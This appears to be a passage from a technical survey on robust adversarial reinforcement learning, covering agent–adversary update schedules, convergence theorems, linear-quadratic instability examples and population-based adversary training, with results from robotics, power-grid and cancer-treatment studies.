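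Resetting either side's parameters is less common. In RARL, each block continues from the parameters that the previous one reached. An adversary trained this way may keep refining one kind of attack and miss others that a new adversary would find. Resetting it too often, though, would leave the agent training against poorly trained adversaries, and resetting the agent would discard the skills it has learned. To avoid poorly trained opponents, Schott and colleagues describe training the agent alone first, then training an adversary against it, and only then updating both.

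### Why a fast adversary helps

With $\theta$ and $\omega$ again standing for the agent's and the adversary's parameters, the agent's worst-case return is

$$\Phi(\theta)=\min_{\omega}J(\theta,\omega).$$

Suppose the adversary always plays its best response, $\omega^*(\theta)$. A small change in $\theta$ then affects the agent's return directly, and also indirectly by changing the adversary's response. But $J$ is flat in $\omega$ at its minimum, so the indirect effect is negligible for small changes. If the best response is unique, this gives

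$$\nabla\Phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega^*(\theta)).$$

An agent that takes ordinary gradient steps, treating the adversary as fixed, is therefore doing gradient ascent on its worst-case return. *Two-timescale* training approximates this without computing the adversary's best response. Both sides update at every step, but the adversary has a much higher learning rate, which keeps it close to its best response.

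In matching pennies, a nested schedule with a learning rate of 0.01 moves $u$ towards zero by 0.01 at each step and then keeps it within 0.01 of zero. Now suppose the players update simultaneously, with small learning rates $a$ for the agent and $b \geq a$ for the adversary. They spiral outward, as in the $xy$ game, until $v$ reaches its limit of 1 or −1. After that, $u$ swings between about $-\sqrt{a/b}$ and $\sqrt{a/b}$. With equal rates, the agent swings all the way from heads to tails, and its worst-case return falls as low as −1. If the adversary learns 4 times as fast as the agent, the worst-case return never falls much below −0.5, and if it learns 100 times as fast, the lowest value is about −0.1.

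Unequal rates did not help in the $xy$ game because nothing there limits how far the adversary can go, so the spiral keeps growing. In this example, the adversary chooses a probability, which is bounded, but it still keeps swinging between always heads and always tails. Only the slow player becomes robust, so the agent should be the slow one.

### What the two-timescale theorem assumes

In *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich proved that two-timescale training works in zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions. The players see the state and act simultaneously, and each learns only from its own actions and rewards. The game ends at each step with probability at least $\zeta>0$. Each player keeps separate action probabilities for every state, mixes in some random exploration and updates the probabilities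 with a basic policy-gradient method.

For a target error $\varepsilon$, the slow player's learning rate is proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's to $\varepsilon^{6}$. With the agent as the slow player and $V^*$ as the value of the game, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*-\Phi(\theta_t)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The required number of episodes $T$ is at most polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\zeta$, the numbers of states and actions, and a measure of how hard it is to reach the important states. Halving $\varepsilon$ means dividing the adversary's learning rate by 64 and the agent's by about 1,450, so the ratio of the adversary's rate to the agent's rises by a factor of about 23. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to find the best exponents, and these rates should not be taken as practical settings.

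The proof depends on *gradient dominance*, which means that when the opponent is fixed, a player whose gradient is close to zero must be close to a best response. This rules out false solutions like those in the game $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$. Policies stored as tables of probabilities have this property if training runs start often enough in the states that best-responding players would visit. The property isn't guaranteed for neural networks, and simulated robots often start every run in nearly the same pose, which may not cover those states.

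The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole run, so a policy drawn at random from the saved ones is good in expectation, but the final policy may not be. Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether the last iterate converges under such simple updates, and Zhang's later guarantee is for a different algorithm. The method also requires deciding beforehand which player learns slowly, which is easy when one designer trains both.

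Daskalakis and colleagues cite a parallel to the theorem, a 1990 result by Anne Condon on simpler games in which only one player acts in each state. If both players keep switching to best responses, they can cycle even if they know exactly how well each action would do, but they converge if one player best-responds while the other improves its policy one round at a time.

### The timescale-separation defence

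In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) used this theory to build a defence for agents that share an environment with others. At each time step, their adversary controls another participant, such as a commercial drone flying near an air traffic control radar, with probability $\epsilon_\pi$. Otherwise, that participant follows its normal policy.

They first compared five schedules on rock-paper-scissors. In four, both players updated the same way, with either gradient steps or full best responses, simultaneously or in turn. None of these got the agent close to its best worst-case return. The nested schedule, in which the adversary best-responds and the agent takes one gradient step, came close.

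Liu and colleagues then proved guarantees for two versions of the defence. One uses the nested schedule, and the other gives each side one gradient update per round, with a much higher learning rate for the adversary. As in the earlier theorem, the policies are stored as tables and the guarantee is for the average policy, but a discount factor replaces the chance of the game ending. The analysis assumes exact gradients.

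For a target error $\delta$, the nested version needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\delta^2$. The two-rate version uses learning rates proportional to $\delta^8$ for the agent and $\delta^4$ for the adversary, and the bound in its proof grows as $1/\delta^{10}$. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 4 for the nested version and by about 1,000 for the two-rate version. But each nested round includes a full best response, so these bounds don't determine which version needs less computation.

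In experiments on Kuhn poker, a three-card game small enough for a search to find exact best responses, the nested version converged fastest and produced the agents hardest to exploit. Two-rate training came close when the rates were far enough apart, and did better than equal-rate training.

Liu and colleagues ran a harder test in RoboSumo, where two simulated multi-legged robots wrestle. They trained neural-network policies with PPO for 30 million time steps, then froze the agents and trained new attackers against them for 20 million. Attackers did worse against agents from two-rate training than against agents trained with equal rates, self-play (practice against copies of oneself), or fictitious play (practice against an average of past opponents). This held for attackers with control probabilities of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. During training, the two-rate agent's score settled quickly while the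 equal-rate agent's oscillated, although those curves come from one random seed.

A new attacker with full control scored 0.90 against an undefended agent and 0.50 against one that had trained with the defence. That gap reflects the whole defence, so the comparison with equal update rates is better evidence about the schedule. That comparison supports updating the adversary faster, but Liu and colleagues describe the separation between the two rates only as sufficient or ample and give no rule for choosing it.

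### Ratios in use

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide each month whether a simulated prostate cancer patient should take a drug or pause it. Pausing lets drug-sensitive cells survive and compete with resistant ones. The adversary chose among 32 variants of the tumour model, which differed in how strongly the cells compete and how fast they grow.

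In this study, each training cycle consisted of four adversary updates with the agent frozen, then one agent update with the adversary frozen. Training ran for 2,000 agent updates, each using 512 newly simulated patients. Both sides used the same learning rate. An update was a full round of PPO with up to 16 gradient steps, so in each cycle the adversary took up to 64 gradient steps and the agent up to 16. The 4:1 ratio therefore isn't directly comparable to a 4:1 ratio in a study that counts single gradient steps.

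The trained agents did well against new adversaries. When the adversary chose the tumour model in a quarter of months on average, patients went 46.6 months without progression under the adversarially trained policy, compared with 39.1 under a policy trained without an adversary. Xie and colleagues did not compare this ratio with others, so the result shows that a ratio of 4 can work, but not whether 1 or 10 would have worked better.

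| Source and task | Adversary's training per agent update | Tested against other schedules? |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, cancer treatment | Four PPO updates at the same learning rate | No |
| Liu and colleagues, Kuhn poker | Exact best response | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, Kuhn poker and RoboSumo | One update at a higher learning rate | Yes, against equal rates |
| Schott and colleagues, survey of the field | More than one update | Reported as usual practice |

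A fair test of the update ratio would hold total simulation constant. If each update uses a separate batch of equal size, four adversary updates per agent update require five batches, while a ratio of 1 requires two. For the same number of agent updates, the higher ratio therefore uses 2.5 times as much simulation.

### Predicting the adversary's response

The agent can estimate how the adversary will respond instead of waiting for it to catch up. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) derives a gradient for this, in which the leader treats the follower's parameters as a function of its own. Huang and colleagues apply this gradient with the agent as leader and the adversary as follower.

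The derivation starts from the fact that the adversary's gradient is zero at its best response:

$$\nabla_\omega J(\theta,\omega^*(\theta))=0.$$

This must remain true as $\theta$ changes, so differentiating with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}J+\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}J\,\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}=0,
\qquad
\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}J\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\omega\theta}J.$$

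The matrix $\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}J$, called the *Hessian*, describes how the adversary's gradient changes with its own parameters. The chain rule then gives the Stackelberg gradient:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\nabla_\theta J-\nabla^2_{\theta\omega}J\,\big(\nabla^2_{\omega\omega}J\big)^{-1}\nabla_\omega J.$$

The first term is the agent's ordinary gradient, and the second accounts for the adversary's response. In a zero-sum game, the second term vanishes once the adversary has reached its best response, because $\nabla_\omega J$ is then zero. It matters when the adversary has not yet adapted fully to the current agent.

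The game $J=\theta\omega+\tfrac{k}{2}\omega^2$, in which only the adversary pays a penalty, shows the correction at work. The adversary's best response is $-\theta/k$, so the agent's worst-case return is $-\theta^2/(2k)$ and it should move towards zero. Suppose $k=0.5$ and both players are at 1. The ordinary gradient is $\omega=1$, which pushes the agent further from zero. The Stackelberg gradient is

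$$\omega-\frac{\theta+k\omega}{k}=-\frac{\theta}{k}=-2,$$

which is exactly the slope of the worst-case return. The adversary's current position has cancelled out, so the agent no longer chases it.

This accuracy takes a lot of computation for neural networks. An adversary with 10,000 parameters has a Hessian with 100 million entries. Software can avoid storing the matrix by repeatedly computing its product with a vector, but it still has to estimate second derivatives from noisy runs. If the Hessian is close to singular, small errors in the estimate produce large errors in the inverse. Away from a minimum, the Hessian may also have negative curvature, and the formula can then predict a response that helps the agent.

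*Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) limits the problem by adding $\lambda I$ to the Hessian before inverting it, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The Stackelberg gradient is unchanged at $\lambda=0$, and the update approaches the ordinary gradient as $\lambda$ grows. In the example above, $\lambda=0.5$ gives −0.5, which has the right sign, but $\lambda=2$ gives 0.4, which moves the agent in the wrong direction.

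Even with the Stackelberg gradient, Fiez and colleagues require the follower (the adversary) to learn faster than the leader (the agent), because the formula assumes that the follower is near its best response. They prove that the only stable resting points in zero-sum games are then local Stackelberg equilibria, whereas ordinary simultaneous gradient steps can also settle at points that are not Nash equilibria. Their convergence guarantees apply when the players start close enough to a local Stackelberg equilibrium.

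Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, is a related method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. It assumes that the opponent will take one gradient step of size $\alpha$, not that it will go all the way to a best response. For an agent facing an adversary, the LOLA gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J-\alpha\,\nabla^2_{\theta\omega}J\,\nabla_\omega J.$$

LOLA replaces the inverse Hessian with the number $\alpha$. It still needs the mixed second derivatives, but it doesn't invert a matrix. When $\lambda$ is large, the regularised Stackelberg gradient approaches the LOLA gradient with $\alpha=1/\lambda$.

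In the $xy$ game, the unregularised Stackelberg gradient does not exist because the follower's Hessian is zero. The LOLA update does exist, and if both players use it with $\alpha$ equal to their learning rate, their updates are exactly the extragradient steps that converge to the solution.

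## A control problem in which the schedule's effect can be calculated

In matching pennies, a bad schedule makes the players cycle. A controller for a physical system can do worse and make the system unstable, so that its state grows without limit. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) showed in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that RARL can cause this instability in one of the simplest problems in control theory, even when both learners know their gradients exactly. The problem has only two parameters, so readers can check most of what happens by hand.

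### The linear-quadratic game

The state $x$ evolves according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,$$

where $u$ is the agent's control and $w$ is the adversary's disturbance. Each policy multiplies the state by a fixed number (or a matrix, if the state has several components), so that $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$. Training adjusts only $K$ and $L$. Substituting the policies gives $x_{t+1}=(A-BK-CL)\,x_t$. In one dimension, the system is *stable* if $|A-BK-CL|<1$, because the state then shrinks towards zero.

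Control theorists usually count costs instead of rewards, so here the agent minimises and the adversary maximises:

$$\min_K\;\max_L\;\sum_t\big(Qx_t^2+R_uu_t^2-R_ww_t^2\big).$$

The agent is penalized for being away from zero and for its effort, and the adversary is penalized for its disturbances, as in Morimoto and Doya's method. A smaller $R_w$ lowers the penalty for disturbances and makes the adversary stronger.

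For a fixed opponent, the cost need not be convex in $K$ or concave in $L$. Even so, *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves under standard conditions that any point where both gradients are zero is a Nash equilibrium. The game therefore has no points where both gradients are zero but the players are not at an equilibrium, unlike the game $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$, where players got stuck at such points.

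The one-dimensional example of Zhang, Hu and Başar has $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=1$, $R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$, which gives

$$x_{t+1}=(2.7+0.45K+0.15L)\,x_t.$$

With no control, the state would grow 2.7-fold at every step. The equilibrium is at $K=-5.50$ and $L=0.88$. Without an adversary, any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 keeps the system stable.

### A stable start that fails

An adversary can gain without limit against an agent that starts at $K=-4.6$, even though the state shrinks to 0.63 of its previous value at each step when there is no adversary. If the adversary pushes with a constant force $w$, the state settles at a distance of $0.15|w|/0.37=0.405|w|$ from zero. The agent's cost there is $(1+4.6^2)x^2=3.64w^2$ per step, while the adversary's penalty for using that force is only $2.07w^2$. The adversary therefore gains a net $1.57w^2$ at every step for as long as it keeps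 pushing.

The square root of 3.64/2.07 is 1.33, which is this controller's *worst-case gain*. In general, the gain compares the size of the agent's costs with the size of the adversary's payments, for the disturbance that makes the ratio largest. Control theorists call it an H-infinity norm. For a stable controller in one dimension it is

$$g(K)=\frac{|C|}{\sqrt{R_w}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{Q+R_uK^2}}{1-|A-BK|}.$$

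A controller is *robustly stable* if it is stable without an adversary and $g(K)<1$. The adversary's problem then has a finite solution. In the example, the controller is robustly stable for $K$ between about −6.66 and −4.95, roughly two fifths of the range that is stable without an adversary.

The same problem occurs in training. With $K$ frozen at −4.6 and the state starting at 1, the total cost is 37 when $L=0$, 103 when $L=2$ and 513 when $L=2.4$. It grows without bound as $L$ approaches 2.47, where the system becomes unstable. Zhang, Hu and Başar gave the adversary a step size of only $10^{-10}$, but its updates still led directly to instability, because smaller steps can't help when the adversary has no best response to converge to.

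### A robust start that also fails

A controller with $K=-6.6$ is robustly stable, with a gain of 0.95. It overcorrects slightly, multiplying the state by −0.27 at each step, so the most damaging disturbance alternates in direction. Even for that disturbance, the adversary's penalty is larger than the loss it causes the agent. In an experiment with 100 updates per side in each round, the adversary converged without difficulty to its best response, $L=-2.56$.

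The agent then trained against this frozen adversary. Because the disturbance is proportional to the state, the adversary's payment is too, and it comes to $2.0736\times2.56^2\,x^2\approx13.6x^2$. The net cost per step is therefore

$$x^2\,(1+K^2-13.6).$$

This is negative whenever $K$ is between −3.55 and 3.55. The agent can then lower the total cost by keeping the state large, since the adversary keeps incurring a penalty for disturbances that are no longer a good choice. As $K$ rises towards −2.92, the state decays more and more slowly and the total cost falls towards minus infinity. Past that point the system is unstable.

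| $K$ | Total cost against the frozen adversary | Total cost against a best response | Next state with no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | 54.1 | 54.1 | −0.27 times the last |
| −5.0 | 12.5 | 40.9 | 0.45 times the last |
| −4.0 | 4.6 | no finite limit | 0.90 times the last |
| −3.5 | −0.8 | no finite limit | 1.13 times the last |
| −3.0 | −53.7 | no finite limit | 1.35 times the last |

A training curve would show only the second column of the table, where the agent's results improve with each row. But by $K=-4$ the agent has lost robust stability, and by $K=-3.5$ it can't control the system even without the adversary.

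At a step size of 0.005, the agent reaches instability in fewer than 100 updates. Ten updates would have left it at $K=-5.46$, close to the equilibrium. Zhang, Hu and Başar point out that if the agent keeps training against the same adversary, cutting the step size to $10^{-10}$ only delays the failure. Stability depends on how far the agent moves before the adversary responds.

The failure at $K=-6.6$ occurs because the adversary's best response leaves the agent with a problem that has no finite solution. This differs from the best-response cycle in matching pennies. Near the equilibrium of the linear example, exact best responses would converge, roughly halving the agent's error each round.

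### One agent step per solved adversary problem

Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is a *double-loop* algorithm, which uses the nested schedule from a robustly stable start. The inner loop trains the adversary from $L=0$ to its best response, $L(K)$, and then the outer loop takes one gradient step on $K$.

The agent's step is

$$K\leftarrow K-\eta\,\nabla_KC(K,L(K))\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $C(K,L)$ is the total cost, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Sigma$ is the expected sum of $x_t^2$ over the run (a matrix in higher dimensions). Dividing by $\Sigma$ gives the *natural* gradient, which doesn't grow just because the run passed through large states.

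Let $P$ be the total cost of $K$ against its best-responding adversary when the state starts at 1, and let $\tilde P=PR_w/(R_w-C^2P)$. In one dimension, the step then becomes

$$K\leftarrow K-2\eta\big[(R_u+B^2\tilde P)K-AB\tilde P\big],\qquad \eta\le\frac{1}{2(R_u+B^2\tilde P)}.$$

At $K=-6.6$, $P$ is 54.1 and $\tilde P$ is 131, so the largest permitted step size is about 0.018. With that step size, the first update moves $K$ to −5.78 and the second to −5.66. After that, each update removes a little over 40 per cent of the remaining error.

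Zhang, Hu and Başar proved that if the initial controller is robustly stable and the step size is within the limit they calculated, every later controller is robustly stable and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. The guaranteed rate is $O(1/N)$ after $N$ agent steps, and convergence is faster near the solution. The inner loop converges faster than $O(1/N)$ if its own step size is small enough, because each update shrinks its error by at least a constant factor.

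The agent needs the step-size limit because lowering its cost is not enough to keep it robust. Without an adversary, cost rises to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so an agent that keeps lowering its cost can't cross the boundary. With an adversary, the worst-case cost is about 48 at the edge of the robustly stable range, near $K=-4.95$, which is less than the 54 at $K=-6.6$, but it is infinite just beyond the edge. From $K=-6.6$, a step slightly more than twice the permitted size would take the agent past the edge.

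### Making the start robust

The algorithm needs a robustly stable controller before adversarial training begins. Zhang, Hu and Başar get one by first reducing the worst-case gain directly. They take any stable controller, estimate the slope of the gain by changing $K$ slightly in both directions, and move downhill:

$$K\leftarrow K-\alpha\,\frac{g(K+\varepsilon)-g(K-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

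When $K$ is a matrix, the method estimates the slope for each entry separately. Starting from $K=-4.6$, where training had failed, the method brought the gain below 1 with $\alpha=0.007$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$. Adversarial training from the new starting point then converged to the equilibrium.

The method requires measuring the gain. Standard software calculates it from a model of the system, and it can also be estimated from data. The gain also has kinks where its slope is undefined, such as at $K=-6$ in the example, and Zhang, Hu and Başar left open whether their procedure always succeeds. *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth $H_{\infty}$ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (Soleymani and Jaillet, 2026) proves convergence rates for methods that minimise this kind of gain in a harder setting, where the controller receives only measurements of the state. The result covers a restricted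 set of controllers.

Schott and colleagues describe training the agent alone first as a way to avoid weak opponents. Whether this produces a suitable starting agent depends on the strength of the adversary. In the example, the best controller without an adversary is $K=-5.20$, which passes with a gain of 0.86. If $R_w$ were 1.2 instead of 2.07, the same controller would fail with a gain of 1.13, although $K=-6$ would still pass with a gain of 0.83.

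### Do the inner problems have to be solved fully?

Zhang, Hu and Başar also simulated schedules that require less computation. From robustly stable starting points, training worked well with one adversary update per agent update. It also worked well with simultaneous updates using the same step size for both players, which would spiral outward in the $xy$ game. In the one-dimensional example, training from the repaired starting point converged quickly with one-to-one updates and a step size of 0.005.

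They had no proof for these schedules. Some runs converged without a robustly stable start, and some runs with several adversary updates per agent update failed despite having one. A robustly stable start seems to make the schedules that need less computation much more reliable, but more adversary updates are not always safer unless the adversary reaches its best response.

*Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) simulates a system with three state variables in runs of five steps. The double loop converged, including from a start close to the edge of the robust set, where the agent step size was about 12 times smaller. The paper also reports divergence, even with exact gradients, under three schedules that need less computation: several adversary steps per agent step, alternating single steps, and simultaneous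 steps with a faster adversary. This doesn't contradict the two-timescale theorem for finite games, which relies on a smoothness property that the cost lacks when states and controls are unbounded.

### Later results on nested algorithms

Later work has made the double loop more practical in three ways. One is to limit the length of the inner loop. The algorithm would become unusable if the number of adversary updates needed for a given accuracy kept growing as the agent changed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) proves that, for its version of the algorithm, a fixed number of updates is enough throughout the run, and that this number depends on the starting controller and the desired accuracy.

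They also improved the guaranteed rate, so that the agent's excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor per outer step. Their agent update is

$$K\leftarrow\frac{AB\tilde P}{R_u+B^2\tilde P}$$

in one dimension, which amounts to recalculating the largest permitted step size every time. In Zhang, Hu and Başar's example it goes from −6.6 to −5.78, −5.52 and then −5.50, reaching the equilibrium to two decimal places in three steps.

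Cui and colleagues also proved that small errors in either loop don't build up, so the controller still ends near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the size of the errors. In *A Reinforcement Learning Look at Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2023), they tested this on the three-variable system with 20 outer steps and 20 inner steps per outer step, adding a random error of size 0.1 to every update of both players. The controller still approached the optimum, and its gain stayed below the required limit throughout.

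The third is to learn without a model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues estimated gradients by perturbing the policies and simulating the results, and proved that the agent stays robust with high probability if the estimates are accurate enough. Wu's 2023 thesis, *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence*, puts the total needed at about $\epsilon^{-9}$ samples for a target error of $\epsilon$. In the journal version of the thesis work, Wu, Barakat and colleagues (2025) reduced this to about $\epsilon^{-2}$ with a simpler nested algorithm, and proved that the final policies converge, not just an average over the run. Halving the error multiplies the first bound by about 500 and the second by 4.

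Nested updates also have guarantees outside linear systems. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that a nested policy-gradient method finds an $\epsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium in games with finitely many states and actions, and that the number of iterations grows at most as $\epsilon^{-11/2}$.

### What does not carry over to neural policies

For a linear controller, a short calculation shows whether the adversary's problem has a finite solution. A neural network controlling a simulated robot has no comparable test, because training new adversaries against it can reveal a weakness but can't rule one out.

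The convergence proofs also require that the game have no false solutions, a condition that neural networks don't guarantee. An adversary stuck at a poor solution gives the agent the wrong gradient, no matter how long the adversary has trained.

Real robots aren't linear either, though the theory allows for some nonlinearity. Zhang, Hu and Başar note that the disturbance can represent the error from treating a nonlinear system as linear. The guarantee then applies only while that error is small enough given the controller's gain. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) applies the same kind of game to a quadrotor and notes that the game's equilibrium is known to match the H-infinity controller only under special conditions such as linearity.

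Many deep RARL systems cap the adversary's force instead of penalizing it. The agent then can't gain from the adversary's penalty, and the total cost of a fixed-length run can't become infinite. Training too long against a frozen adversary would lead to overfitting instead of an unbounded cost. The linear example supports keeping blocks of agent updates short and checking the agent's robustness before adversarial training begins, but its step sizes and update counts can't be transferred to a neural network.

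## Overfitting to one adversary

An agent overfits to an adversary when it learns to beat that one and stays weak against others.

Vinitsky and colleagues describe a side wind that shows how this happens. In a simplified version, the wind pushes with average force $w$ over a run, positive from the north, negative from the south and never stronger than 1. The robot leans north by an amount $k$, and its return is $-(w-k)^2$, so it does best when its lean balances the wind. If the adversary always blows from the north at full strength, the best lean is 1, for a return of 0. With that lean, the robot gets −1 if the wind stops and −4 if it blows from the south at full strength. A robot that stands upright gets −1 in either full-strength wind and 0 in still air. The leaning robot therefore has the higher training return, even though the upright robot is more robust.

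An adversary that could blow strongly from either side would train the robot not to lean, but noise drawn afresh at each step tends to cancel out. The usual policy in continuous control draws each action from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. If $m$ and $s$ stay the same for $T$ steps, the average push has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s/\sqrt{T}$. With $m=0$, $s=1$ and 100 steps, the average push exceeds 0.5 in size less than once in a million runs. With $m=1$, the wind is strong but always blows from the north. No choice of $m$ and $s$ gives an average near 1 in half of the runs and near −1 in the other half.

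An adversary whose policy depends on the state might avoid this by pushing the robot in whichever direction it has already drifted. But Vinitsky and colleagues' agent sees the same state as the adversary, so it can learn to predict that push too.

### Frozen adversaries and learning adversaries

Unlike a frozen adversary, one that is still learning should be able to exploit the robot's lean by reversing the wind, but gradient steps may never produce that reversal. Suppose the robot starts upright, the wind starts at 0.1 from the north, and both sides take small, equal steps. The adversary gains by strengthening the north wind, and the robot responds by leaning further. The wind reaches its cap of 1 when the robot's lean is 0.9. A full south wind would now raise the robot's loss from 0.01 to 3.61, but the adversary would first have to weaken the north wind, which would initially reduce the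 loss. The adversary therefore keeps the wind at 1 while the robot's lean approaches 1. Noise in the gradients may eventually switch the wind to the south, and the robot then starts to lean the other way, which is a training cycle.

Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) used a frozen adversary in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. Their agent runs a simulated electricity grid by rerouting power and adjusting generators, and the adversary disconnects one line every 50 steps. They took the agent design that had won a grid-control competition and trained it for 100 epochs without an adversary, then for another 100 against an adversary that had already learned to cause blackouts. On their scale, an agent that does nothing in an undisturbed grid scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

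| Adversary used in training | Score against random disconnections | Score against the learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | −72.1 | −76.5 |
| Random | −60.2 | −85.7 |
| Learned | −24.1 | −39.0 |

Training against the learned adversary lengthened the average time to a blackout under that adversary's attacks from about 4 simulated hours to 28. It also helped against random disconnections, which the agent had not trained on, so what the agent learned was not specific to one adversary. Training on random disconnections gave no protection against the learned adversary.

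These tests don't measure fresh-adversary return, because Pan and colleagues never trained a new adversary against the hardened agent. They do have some evidence that a single adversary can find many of the dangerous attacks in this task. An adversary trained against one competition agent cut a second agent's score to −64.9, lower than the −50.6 the second agent scored against an adversary trained to attack it. This may be because some power lines are critical whichever agent runs the grid.

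Pan and colleagues froze the adversary because they expected joint training to converge slowly and add no robustness. They didn't test this. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), which they cite for it, retrained agents against fixed adversaries rather than training both together.

### Several adversaries at once

Vinitsky and colleagues' remedy is to train $n$ adversaries alongside the agent:

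$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\omega_i).$$

Each adversary starts from its own random parameters. The algorithm picks one at random for each run, updates the agent on all the runs, and updates each adversary only on the runs it took part in. The adversaries get no reward for differing from one another, so any variety comes from their initial parameters and from noise in their gradients.

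In the wind example, suppose two of three adversaries settle on a north wind and one on a south wind. The robot's best lean is then 1/3, and its worst return is about −1.8 instead of −4. If each adversary is equally likely to start on either side, all three start on the same side 25 per cent of the time. With five adversaries, this falls to about 6 per cent.

The experiments used the hopper, cheetah and ant, with ten random seeds for each method. Adversaries could add up to 0.25 to each of the agent's actions, which ranged from −1 to 1. To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues ran a swap test, in which the agent from each seed faced the adversaries from every other seed. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own and far worse against those from other seeds. Agents trained with three did about equally well against all of them.

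A low score in a swap test proves that an agent has overfitted, because the adversary that beat it has the same limits as the one it trained with. A high score is weaker evidence that the agent hasn't overfitted, because the swapped adversaries learned to attack other agents. The three-adversary scores are also averages over three adversaries, so one dangerous adversary could go unnoticed. Andam and colleagues found this problem in their tests of learned attackers, where an agent with catastrophic failures ranked first by both mean and median return. They recommend averaging only the worst fraction of results.

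Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries trained in a group might simply be weaker, so they also tested the agents without an adversary, under changed physics. The validation tests scaled mass and friction over the ranges given earlier. Eight further tests gave some parts of the body or floor the highest friction in the validation range and the rest the lowest.

The comparison included *domain randomisation*, which has no adversary. The designer picks a range for each physical quantity, and the simulator draws new values from these ranges for every training run. Here the ranges were the same as in the validation tests, which gave this method an advantage.

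| Task and test | No adversary | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, further tests | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Cheetah, further tests | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
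| Ant, further tests | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a single adversary gave the agents almost no benefit on the validation tests, and slightly lowered the hopper's and cheetah's returns. This conflicts with Pinto and colleagues' results. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto's hand-picked points of attack, such as the hopper's foot, may explain the difference.

Training against several adversaries helped the hopper a great deal and the cheetah moderately, but for the ant the gain over a single adversary was too small to matter much. With three adversaries, the hopper scored more than 2,000 on five of the eight further tests but only about 600 on the other three, hardly more than with no adversary, so its average is misleading. With domain randomisation, it scored about 1,600 on all eight.

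With domain randomisation, the cheetah agent learned to run well on slippery ground but did much worse elsewhere, so its return was lower than that of an agent trained without disturbances. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. With an adversary, the designer doesn't have to choose such a range, but still has to choose how the adversary acts and how strong it is.

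### Population size

On the hopper, Vinitsky and colleagues tried populations of up to 11 adversaries, stopping there because their machines ran out of memory. Performance on the further tests rose up to three adversaries and then tended to decline. They kept total simulation constant, so each adversary's share of a 100,000-step batch fell from about 33,000 steps with three adversaries to 9,000 with 11. Performance may have declined because the agent spent much of its training beating poorly trained adversaries, but the researchers did not establish this.

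In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) removed this limit by giving every opponent as many steps as the agent, so training with $n$ opponents takes $n+1$ times the agent's own steps. They also used a harder test than swapping, freezing each agent after 25 million steps and training new adversaries against it for up to 50 million.

In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. A new adversary needed almost twice as many training steps to get ahead of an agent trained with 80 opponents as to get ahead of one trained by self-play. Adversaries that kept training still beat the 80-opponent agents on average. Adversaries attacking the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end. Czempin and Gleave attribute this decline to unstable adversary training,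 which is a reason to look at an adversary's best result as well as its last one.

In Simple Push, the agent must infer which of two landmarks is the target by watching its opponent. Training against two opponents protected the agent as well as training against 16. New adversaries needed at least as many training steps as the agent to get ahead of it, and even with twice as many they were only slightly ahead.

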